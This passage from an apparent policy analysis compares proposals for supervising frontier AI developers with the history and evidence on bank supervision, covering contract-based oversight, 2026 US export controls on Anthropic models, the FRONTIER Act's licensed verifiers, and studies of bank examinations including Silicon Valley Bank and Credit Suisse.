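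Rosenbacke and colleagues make much the same criticism, but they think a contract could supply the missing powers. An independent team would work inside each developer, paid from a pooled fund so that no company paid its own supervisors. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the end of that path, a person who does not report to the chief executive could stop any action on a short published list. The list might include starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

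A developer that signed alone would slow itself down while its rivals carried on, so under the proposal the stops on training and release would take effect only after an agreed number of developers had signed. In the meantime, any developer could publish how long it takes to build each generation of models and how long an independent team takes to check it. Outsiders could then see whether the checking was falling behind.

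The paper's precedent is the New York clearing house, through which the city's banks settled payments with one another before the United States had a central bank. When rumours spread, the clearing house examined its member banks, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. The paper presents this as the start of bank supervision, with statutory supervision coming later. That oversimplifies the history, because some states were already supervising banks when the clearing house opened in 1853. A bigger problem is that the clearing house's members had strong reasons to submit. A run on one bank could spread to the others, and an expelled bank lost a service it used daily. An AI developer that left a supervision contract would lose nothing comparable.

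The paper acknowledges that a contract "binds least when it matters most", since a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. It suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business, which would recreate some of the clearing house's leverage. It treats a law as necessary in the long run and the contract as a way to build expertise until there is one. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

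### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has already forced a developer to withdraw models, without a supervisor or a law designed for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic responded by disabling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer, foreign or not, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

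The department dropped the licence requirement 18 days later, in a letter dated 30 June that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was not immediately clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

LawAI's 2024 memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* had already listed export regulations among the most promising powers the government could use without new legislation, though it said robust oversight would almost certainly require new laws. Export controls are a poor substitute for a supervisor's remedies because they regulate who may have access to a model, but don't directly address how safe it is. A supervisor with fuller powers could have asked for test records or required a particular safeguard, and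 most customers might not have noticed.

Before 1966, the OCC's only real sanction was closing a bank, so it often held back. The Commerce Department also had a blunt tool, but the department used it. Anthropic did not object to the principle. Two days before the letter, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models. After the letter, the company called for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

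The episode only partly supports Wills. The department exercised very broad discretion and left outsiders guessing about what would satisfy it, and a supervisor with many milder remedies might still choose the harshest one. But the episode suggests that officials will act against a model that alarms them whether or not a law provides a process. The realistic alternative to supervision may therefore be improvised orders, and opponents who assume it is no intervention are probably wrong.

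By July the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The idea was based on FINRA, a private body that oversees American brokers and is itself supervised by a federal agency. Such a regulator would fall somewhere between a contract and a government supervisor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* stressed that how well it worked would depend heavily on its design.

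### Which premises could evidence settle?

Most of the case for supervision rests on claims of fact, though some are much easier to check than others.

| Premise | Type of claim | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for AI soon become outdated | Fact | How often legislators have to revise the thresholds and definitions in AI laws |
| Developers will game predictable reports | Fact | Comparisons of their filings with their internal records |
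| The worst dangers arise before release | Fact, in part a forecast | Incident records that separate internal use from public use |
| There are few enough developers to supervise closely | Fact | DIGIT's published list of registered companies |
| Access and discretion together reduce danger | Fact | Studies of bank examinations, then experience with AI developers |
| The benefits justify giving officials this much discretion | Value judgement | Evidence on the size of the risks, and on how officials have used such powers |

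The number of developers is the easiest to establish, and DIGIT's register should provide a rough count early in 2027. The claim about gaming is difficult to test because researchers would need access to internal records, which developers are unlikely to grant unless someone makes them.

Wills's claim that no other form of regulation would work also depends on how well the alternatives perform. The disclosure laws in California and New York are too new to judge. The case for supervision becomes weaker if developers correct serious weaknesses because they have to publish their frameworks, and stronger if the frameworks turn out to be vague and officials cannot tell whether developers follow them.

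### Drawbacks that supporters concede

Wills acknowledges several drawbacks. Officials with wide discretion may use it arbitrarily, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of law, and companies may not know how to comply when so much depends on a supervisor's judgement. An overzealous supervisor could block useful products. The supervisor's remit could also grow until less serious problems distract its staff from catastrophic risks. To prevent this, Bennett proposes giving matters such as privacy and discrimination to other regulators, though he concedes that this would be hard in practice.

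A supervisor that holds developers' secrets becomes a target for hackers. Bennett would reduce this risk by having supervisors study a model's internals at the developer's offices, without taking a copy away. Hill points out that continuous supervision is also expensive for the companies being supervised, which can strengthen large companies and keep out smaller rivals that can't afford it. Some critics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI are promoting oversight partly for that reason.

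Supervisors would also depend on the companies to select and organise most of what they see, because no team could read everything. Company staff who want to hide something can still discuss it in person. Bennett replies that evasion is a problem for every form of regulation, and that supervisors with full access are in the best position to detect it. But he accepts that supervision makes regulatory capture more likely, even with remedies such as rotating staff between companies, because supervisors use their discretion largely in secret and work closely with the companies they oversee.

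## The case against relying on supervisors

Wills and Bennett think close oversight is worth the risk of regulatory capture and arbitrary decisions. Daniel Tarullo doubts that supervision is reliable even in banking, where supervisors have two centuries of practice and strong legal powers. Others agree that someone should inspect AI developers, but would give most of the work to government-licensed private firms.

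### Why supervision disappoints even in banking

Tarullo first argues that Congress has never said how safe supervisors should make banks. It cannot have meant perfectly safe, because a bank that took no risk would hold only government bonds and lend to nobody. Some risk is worth accepting, but without an official statement of how much, people can blame supervisors for almost any bank failure, and supervisors cannot show that a particular failure was one the country should have tolerated.

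Politics pushes supervisors towards leniency. In normal times almost everyone wants more credit. In January 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property. Members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth, and a House subcommittee held a hearing that September. Within a few years more than 500 banks had failed, many of them after heavy losses on commercial property loans.

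Lenient supervision is also hard for outsiders to detect. A bank knows when an examiner asks too much, and can complain to the examiner's superiors or to a friendly member of Congress. When an examiner misses a flaw in a bank's risk model, nobody complains, and the flaw may cause no losses for years. By contrast, people who live beside a polluted river can often tell that the inspectors are failing. Agency heads see more than the public does, but they cannot repeat their staff's work at every bank. According to Tarullo, supervisors have occasionally ignored an instruction they disagreed with but reported that they had followed it.

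His most original argument is that agency heads' attempts to fix this discourage supervisors from investigating unexpected problems. Since agency heads cannot watch their staff closely, they give them priorities, such as checking how banks manage a fast-growing type of loan. Each new worry adds an item, until the priorities become a checklist. A supervisor who notices something odd that is not on the list would have to take time from the listed items to investigate it, and superiors might dismiss the concern. That could damage the supervisor's career and, if the bank heard about it, their authority there. Working through the checklist is safer, because if the bank later fails for an unlisted reason, the supervisor can at least say that they followed instructions.

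Supervisors also have reason to fear an official report that blames them after a bank fails. Tarullo has asked many of them about this over the years, and they generally answered that any one bank will probably not fail, whereas displeasing their superiors has immediate consequences.

Attempts to make supervision systematic discourage the independent judgement that justifies having supervisors as well as rules. They can also burden banks, because supervisors may issue findings over minor matters to show they have covered an item on their list. A bank can face too many demands and still fail because of a danger nobody examined.

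Tarullo concludes that supervision is usually fairly effective but will fail periodically, sometimes spectacularly, even under leaders who want it to be strict. For example, the supervisory lapses before the 2023 bank failures continued under agency heads from both parties.

### What Tarullo would change

He would not abolish supervision. Without it, capital rules would have to be much stricter to give the same protection, which would reduce lending or drive it to less regulated firms. He also sees little promise in paying supervisors bonuses tied to the price of a bank's shares and bonds. Prices cannot reflect dangers that investors do not know about, and a bank may fail long after the responsible supervisor has moved on. Publishing more supervisory information would not reveal what supervisors had missed, and it might lead them to put less in writing. Smaller changes could help a little,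 such as a deadline for answering staff who want to escalate a problem.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve created a more ambitious form of supervision for the eight American banks classed as globally systemically important. Senior supervisors sit on a committee with specialists in markets and financial stability, and staff can raise tentative concerns informally, with less risk to their careers. Tarullo thinks this arrangement is better at finding new dangers, though some participants told him it had become rigid. The main obstacle to extending it is cost, because the agencies could not staff it for thousands of other banks.

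Tarullo sees the most hope in AI. An agency would have its own model to read banks' filings, confidential examination records and data on the wider financial system, and flag anything worrying. Supervisors would have to investigate each flag and record their conclusions, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. The model could raise unwelcome concerns more freely than junior examiners, who may worry about their careers. The records would also show who had dismissed a warning. Tarullo admits that the idea is speculative and would take time. An agency supervising AI developers would face a further difficulty if it copied the idea, because the most capable models come from the companies it would be supervising.

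### How much of this applies to AI?

The checklist problem comes from how agencies manage people, so an AI supervisor would probably have it too. The problem could be worse for AI, because a list of known dangers would go out of date faster. But the arrangement that is too expensive for thousands of banks looks feasible for a handful of developers. One committee could discuss all the developers and hear a junior examiner's doubts early.

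The lack of a safety standard would be a bigger problem for AI supervisors than for financial supervisors, who at least have capital rules as a rough guide to how much risk the government accepts.

Political pressure on AI supervisors would probably be more balanced than it is on bank supervisors. In banking, borrowers push for leniency, and few groups demand stricter supervision when the economy is doing well. AI developers, investors and customers would also push for leniency, but AI already has organised critics who push the other way. When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft AI bill in June 2026, a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

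Outsiders can also test an AI model after its release, while investors cannot inspect a bank's loan files. This makes lax supervision of public models easier to detect, but outsiders cannot test the models that a developer uses only internally, which worry Bennett most. AI supervisors could also get even less feedback than bank supervisors. Banks fail often enough for investigators to study what supervisors missed, but an AI supervisor might go years without a catastrophe and be unable to tell whether it was doing well or was lucky.

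Other parts of Tarullo's argument belong to banking alone, because AI developers have no close equivalent of deposit insurance or bank runs.

### The objection to discretion

A company should be able to find out in advance what the law requires, and to challenge officials who exceed it. Supervision makes both difficult. Banks usually comply with requests that are not legally binding, so they may have no formal order to challenge in court.

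Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before making it binding. Banks argue that supervisors evade this requirement when they impose new standards through private pressure. Tarullo thinks existing statutes amply justify supervisors' discretion, and courts have not seriously restricted it. He accepts that the Supreme Court might eventually restrict it.

The Federal Reserve's stress tests show a drawback of meeting this objection. Every year the Fed estimates how well large banks would withstand a severe downturn, and the results can increase the capital they must hold. Officials used to choose the scenarios without public comment. In December 2024 the Fed, citing changes in administrative law, announced that it would start inviting comment. The new process is fairer, but it lets banks see the test early. If an AI supervisor published its tests in advance,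 developers could prepare their models to pass without making the models much safer.

Discretion also lets a government loosen oversight without changing any rules, which Tarullo calls "stealth deregulation". President Trump's appointees have told bank supervisors to concentrate on material financial risks and give less attention to banks' processes, and they are cutting supervisory staff. Under the Fed's revised ratings, a large bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient. Tarullo considers the narrow focus on financial risks "badly misguided", though he agrees that supervisors have sometimes fussed over procedure. Outsiders cannot judge how much protection the country has lost. They don't know, for instance, whether supervisors still check banks' models for estimating possible trading losses.

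A Supreme Court decision in June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter*, will probably make federal supervision depend more on who is president. The court struck down the law that stopped presidents from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects the same reasoning to cover the OCC and the FDIC, though probably not the Federal Reserve. A president could probably also dismiss the leaders of a new federal AI supervisor without cause. The ruling does not apply to DFS, which is a state agency, but a new governor could still appoint a superintendent with different priorities.

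### Licensing private verifiers instead

Under private verification, the government would set the goal and independent specialists would judge whether developers meet it. The specialists could be easier to recruit than civil servants, and several competing firms might develop better methods than one agency would. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out such a scheme in detail.

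Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It turns one part of the broader Great American AI Act proposal into a separate bill, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Its supporters want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verification, called it "the most complete federal framework yet" for that purpose.

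A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the scheme. The bill divides the bigger developers into two groups by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion.

Large developers would have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, as in New York, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for it. They would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed it. Very large developers would also need a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

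| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Every year | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who does the work | A qualified third party, without a licence | An organisation with a licence from the Under Secretary |
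| Rule on payment | Pay may not depend on the result | None in the bill, though regulations could add one |

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan that describes its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. A very large developer would then hire one of the licensed organisations.

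The developer would have to give its verifier prompt access to unredacted documents, staff and systems, and the assessment would include models used only inside the company. The developer could impose reasonable security measures to protect trade secrets. If these seriously limited what the verifier saw, the report would have to disclose this.

The verifier would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not see it first and press for changes. The report would list weaknesses and recommend fixes. The lead assessor would certify in writing that the report was accurate and left out nothing material, and that the verifier was qualified, free of conflicts of interest and in compliance with the rules.

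The developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps were enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer would send this opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the verifier would have seven days to report it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time.

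The bill does not clearly require the developer to make the repairs. A developer that failed to respond, or lied about its response, could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but one that openly refused a recommendation might not. Regulations could require some repairs.

The verifier would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model, at first for up to 45 days and later for renewable 90-day periods. The bill has few remedies between a recommendation and a suspension, which is roughly the gap Congress filled for bank supervisors in 1966 and 1978.

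The suspension power partly addresses the complaint about discretion. The Secretary would have to state the conditions for lifting a suspension order, and the developer could get a hearing. The power would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Anthropic on that ground.

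The FRONTIER Act also sets the kind of standard that Tarullo says Congress never gave bank supervisors. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But verifiers would have to weigh as yet unseen benefits against disasters whose probability nobody can measure, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

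The scheme would also still need capable officials. The Under Secretary would have to tell good methods from bad when granting licences, and notice when a verifier became careless. That may take fewer people than supervising developers directly, but Tarullo's monitoring problem would remain, because Commerce officials would now depend on a verifier's account of its findings.

### Who pays the verifier?

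The developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it. A verifier that reported serious weaknesses could lose the contract to a more lenient competitor, since the bill does not restrict switching. Each lost client would be a serious loss for the verifier because very few companies are big enough to need this service.

Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several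 things at once, so it cannot show how much the source of payment alone mattered.

Credit ratings are a more famous example but weaker evidence. Before the 2008 crisis, the issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities. Capital rules treated AAA-rated mortgage securities as very low-risk if a specialist insurer had guaranteed them. When the housing market collapsed, borrowers defaulted and some of the insurers could not pay, as Tarullo recounts. The fees may have led the agencies to give generous ratings, but many investors who earned nothing from ratings also misjudged the housing market.

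In accounting, the worry has often been that auditors do other business with their clients. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting and other work for Enron than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors of public companies from selling most consulting services to their audit clients and created a board to inspect the auditors. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that it still lacks truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

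The bill tries to address conflicts of interest. It would bar a compliance auditor and its client from having a financial interest in each other. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. They would lose their licences if a change compromised their independence, and Congress's audit office would report every year on threats to that independence. The extra assessments would let the Under Secretary have findings reproduced, much like the rechecks in Gujarat.

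Even a verifier paid a fixed fee would worry about keeping its client, so verifiers also need to be assigned at random and paid from a central pool. The pooled fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed for supervision by contract would work well, particularly if officials also assigned the verifiers.

The bill's main sanction for a bad verifier is the loss of its licence, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if a model the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient repair, and that the developer was to blame for not making it. The rule should discourage lenient reports, but it may also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, much like bank examiners who issue findings over minor matters. And if only two or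 three verifiers existed, officials might hesitate to close one, as the OCC once hesitated to close banks.

Lawsuits would add little pressure on verifiers to be careful. The bill protects licensed verifiers from claims over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless a victim can prove that wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Without some protection, firms might refuse to do the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But this protection is broad enough to cover careless work.

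### The bill's prospects and New York

The FRONTIER Act has support from both parties but has made little visible progress. In late August, PRIA's legislation tracker entry, *FRONTIER Act*, listed three Democratic and two Republican cosponsors and no recorded votes. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect. If it lapses, its sponsors could introduce it again.

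If Congress did pass the bill, it would probably override most of the RAISE Act. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. New York's ownership register and levy might survive, because they do not clearly fall into any of those categories, but DIGIT would have little left to oversee. The state's Attorney General could still opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers under the federal law. Roll Call reported that the June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, but the July bill sets no end date.

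The bill's timing could also leave a gap. Its ban on state laws would apply as soon as it became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first verifier with room for a client.

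## Do bank examinations reduce risk?

Tarullo thinks bank supervision usually works fairly well but sometimes fails badly. Economists have found good evidence that it usually works, mostly at smaller banks. Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, which both collapsed in March 2023, show how it can fail.

The effect of examinations is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that supervisors examined American banks every 177 days on average in the last year before failure, compared with every 415 days for all banks. A simple comparison of the two groups might therefore suggest that examinations cause failures. To avoid this problem, the best studies use cases in which banks received more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their riskiness.

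### The supervisors who would not move to Dallas

One such accident affected savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly made home mortgages. In September 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised thrifts in Texas and four nearby states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had better flights. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, and only two of those who stayed were field supervisors. Those two divided almost 500 thrifts between them. Later in the decade, a normal load was three or fewer per supervisor. Full oversight took about two years to return.

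*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compares the district's federally chartered thrifts with those elsewhere under the same federal rules. It measures how much each group changed after the move, so that existing differences would not distort the result. In the district that lost its supervisors, risky property investments as a share of assets rose about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than elsewhere, and the gap passed seven points by the end of 1985. These thrifts also grew 15% to 21% more. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they made more use of accounting items such as goodwill. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to other thrifts, at a time when the average thrift's official capital was only about 3.5%.

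The results barely changed when Kandrac and Schlusche left out Texas, where an oil-driven property boom might have explained the extra risk-taking. Thrifts in Arkansas also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, though neither state produced much oil. Similar commercial banks in the same district had a different supervisor and showed no such increase in risk. The thrifts' risky investments stopped rising in 1986, when 250 staff from other districts arrived for six weeks of intensive examinations.

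Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervisors caused about 24 extra failures and cost the thrifts' deposit insurer $5.4 billion. They assumed that risky investments raised the chance of failure as much as they did in other districts, so this estimate is rougher than the others.

This study is the strongest evidence that supervision itself restrains risk, separately from the rules. However, the move almost ended supervision, so the study provides little evidence about whether a well-staffed agency should hire more people. The thrifts also had unusual freedom to gamble, because Congress had just allowed them to make types of investments that few of their managers understood.

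The study also suggests that the staff who matter most are those who judge the quality of a thrift's loans and press its board to change course. These were the people who resigned. More of the district's examiners, a separate group, stayed, although examinations per thrift fell by 28% and became much shorter. The examiners mostly checked accounts against the rules and could not ask for corrections.

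### More attention for similar banks

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) studies a smaller difference in supervision. The Federal Reserve's twelve districts still have their 1913 boundaries, so a bank that ranks fourth by size in one district might rank tenth in another. Each district concentrates on its largest banks. Staff time records from 2006 to 2014 show that roughly the top five in each district received more than twice the supervisory hours expected for their size, complexity and condition.

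The researchers matched each top-ranked bank with two similar but lower-ranked banks in other districts and compared their performance from 1991 to 2014. The top-ranked banks had about a quarter fewer bad loans, and their earnings were about 40% less volatile. The differences were largest in downturns, when bank failures do the most harm. Despite being safer, the top-ranked banks grew as fast and earned as much as the others.

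The result is less certain than the one from Dallas. The gap in bad loans is only marginally significant, and big banks in small districts may have other advantages, such as weaker competition, that the matching did not fully capture. The study also cannot show what supervisors did with the extra hours. Supervisors may have supported the bank's risk managers in arguments with its traders and lenders, as Hirtle and her colleagues suggest, or passed on good practices from other banks.

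### Stricter and more lenient examiners

Healthy state-chartered banks often have two supervisors, a state agency and a federal one, which take turns examining them every 12 or 18 months. Because a set schedule determines which agency examines a bank, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) could compare how state and federal examiners judged the same bank. From 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. The gap was widest for the management score, which depends most on judgement.

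During federal turns, banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital. They were probably admitting losses sooner rather than becoming riskier. State examiners were especially lenient when local unemployment was high, and their agencies often had fewer resources. The researchers found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them, a common explanation for regulatory capture.

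CSBS (2018), the association of state bank supervisors, objected that state and federal examiners decide the rating together in a joint examination, so it can't be attributed to one agency. The objection is fair for joint examinations, but these mostly involve larger banks, and Agarwal and colleagues got the same results when they excluded the larger banks that the FDIC supervises. The gap in strictness may not be permanent, though, since a study of ratings in 2022 found state agencies just as strict as federal ones.

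Correia and colleagues used the same rotation to study the effects of strict supervision during the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that happened to be under federal examiners when the crisis began were more likely to be marked as troubled early, and the overstretched agencies kept concentrating on the banks they had already marked. Stricter supervision made banks recognise more losses and pay out less in dividends. It also raised their chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, a large effect given that only 3.4% of banks in the sample failed. The failures came about a year sooner, and the deposit insurer's losses on them were lower by about 9% of the bank's assets, compared with an average loss of 23%. But strictly supervised banks also lent less, including to businesses that were still repaying their loans.

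Reduced supervision in the 1980s and stricter supervision after 2008 both led to more bank failures. These findings are compatible because supervisors can discourage a healthy bank from taking on too much risk, but the best they can do with a bank that is already insolvent is close it before it loses more. The number of failures alone is therefore not enough to judge whether supervisors are doing a good job.

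### Detection and escalation

A supervisor can fail to detect a problem, or detect it but fail to escalate when the firm doesn't fix it. Better access and expertise help supervisors detect problems, while escalation depends on legal powers and the will to use them.

Bank supervisors usually detect ordinary failures in advance, at least by a bank's final year. Of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023, 87% had one of the two worst CAMELS ratings in their final year and only 7% had one of the two best, according to Correia and colleagues. These figures partly reflect supervisors' own decisions, because supervisors choose when to close a bank. Over longer periods, simple measures from banks' accounts predicted failure better than the ratings did.

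Examiners find things that banks have not disclosed. Banks often correct their published accounts just after an examination, and when a bank is close to failure, the corrections usually show that its finances are worse than it had reported. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a Columbia SIPA presentation on the newest research, reports that supervisory ratings largely reflect public data but also contain information that outsiders lack, especially when examiners work on site.

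Supervisors were slower to respond to the risk that brought down Silicon Valley Bank. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?* (Gopalan and Granja, 2024) found that examiners began downgrading the most exposed banks only in the second quarter of 2022, after most banks had disclosed large losses on their bonds. Even then, examiners lowered the market-risk score of only about 16% of the most exposed banks they inspected, compared with 8% of the least exposed. They did not noticeably mark banks down for relying on uninsured deposits, which customers are quick to withdraw, though some of the estimates behind this finding are imprecise.

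### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and most of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021 as customers deposited the money they had raised, and the bank invested much of that money in long-term bonds. Seven weeks after the bank failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision of the bank.

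| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | The bank's growth moves it to the Federal Reserve's programme for large banks |
| November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on how the bank manages liquidity |
| May 2022 | Examiners issue three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| November 2022 | Examiners issue a finding on the bank's modelling of interest-rate risk |
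| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital |
| 9 March 2023 | Customers withdraw more than $40 billion, and the bank expects requests for about $100 billion more the next day |
| 10 March 2023 | California's regulator closes the bank |

The Federal Reserve had issued the bank 54 findings since 2019, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022, about three times the average at similar banks. But the findings mostly concerned the bank's processes, and supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. In three successive yearly examinations, they had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk before they issued the November finding. Correia and colleagues note that the bank had a CAMELS rating of 2, or "satisfactory".

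The slow escalation was at least as damaging. The review concluded that supervisors did not do enough to make the bank fix the problems they had found. They had planned to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they did so. Supervisory staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Their caution delayed action by months, and the bank failed less than two days after the run began.

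To save the bank, supervisors would have had to spot the danger earlier and also demand much more than they usually did. Gopalan and Granja estimate that if examiners across the country had begun downgrading banks six months sooner, those banks' unrealised losses on bonds would have been $9.44 billion lower by the end of 2022, a reduction equal to only about 1% of their core capital. Downgrades did lead banks to move some money from long-term bonds into cash, but the change was small.

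The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that the bank's failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion. A bank's financial indicators can look healthy until the week it fails. The inspector general recommended that supervisors of large banks assess future risks as well as current indicators.

### Credit Suisse

Failed escalation played an even larger part at Credit Suisse, where supervisors had known about the main problems for years. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, reported in December 2023 that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank in the years before the collapse and recorded 382 points that required action, 113 of which it classed as high or critical risk. It had also completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. Scandals and losses continued, and customers withdrew huge sums in late 2022.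 On 15 March 2023, FINMA and the Swiss central bank stated that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later, the government announced that its rival UBS would take it over.

FINMA said it had reached the limits of its legal powers. It could not fine banks, and Switzerland had no system that made named senior managers answerable for particular areas of a bank. FINMA asked for the power to fine, for such a system, and for stronger rules on how banks are governed.

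FINMA had an obvious reason to blame its limited powers for Credit Suisse's collapse. It could already restrict a bank's business, ban individuals from senior jobs and withdraw a licence. But withdrawing the licence of a bank this large could have caused the crisis FINMA was trying to prevent. It is less clear that fines would have helped, because the scandals continued after Credit Suisse agreed in 2014 to pay American authorities about $2.6 billion for helping clients evade tax.

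The two cases suggest different reforms. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had a full range of remedies but used them too slowly, so extra powers would probably not have helped much. FINMA used many of its powers, but it had few options between ordering the bank to fix problems and closing it.

### Why the studies say little about rare catastrophes

The studies measure average effects on common outcomes, such as bad loans, mostly at banks that are small by modern standards. Hirtle and colleagues could not test whether supervision prevents failures because too few banks in their sample had failed. They also had to leave out the largest banks because there were no similar banks elsewhere that received less attention to compare them with.

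| Study | Firms compared | Main outcomes | What the comparison cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandrac and Schlusche | Federally chartered thrifts in the 1980s | Risky investments, growth and capital | The effect of a modest change in staffing |
| Hirtle and colleagues | Banking groups with assets under about $100 billion | Bad loans and volatility of earnings | Effects on failures or on the largest banks |
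| Agarwal and colleagues | Mostly small state-chartered banks in good condition | Ratings, reported losses and capital | The effect of having no examinations |
| Correia and colleagues | State-chartered banks with assets under $10 billion, in the 2008 crisis | Recognised losses, closures and their cost | Effects on large or national banks |

Supervision can make banks safer on average without preventing the worst outcomes. Silicon Valley Bank once had more than $200 billion in assets. Most of its bonds had government backing, so it faced little risk of borrowers defaulting, and a study that judged banks by their share of bad loans would have found little wrong with it. If examiners made a thousand banks lend more carefully but missed one large bank's exposure to interest rates, the average would improve, but the country could still have a crisis.

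Bad loans are still a useful measure in banking because they are known to make failure more likely. About 550 American banks failed between 2000 and 2023, which gave researchers plenty of cases to study. There is no similar record linking an AI developer's everyday conduct to the chance of a catastrophe.

The two bank collapses of 2023 can't settle whether examinations reduce risk. Tarullo warns against judging supervision as a whole by them. Supervisors may also have prevented other failures, and confidentiality rules would keep the public from hearing about those.

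### What this means for AI developers

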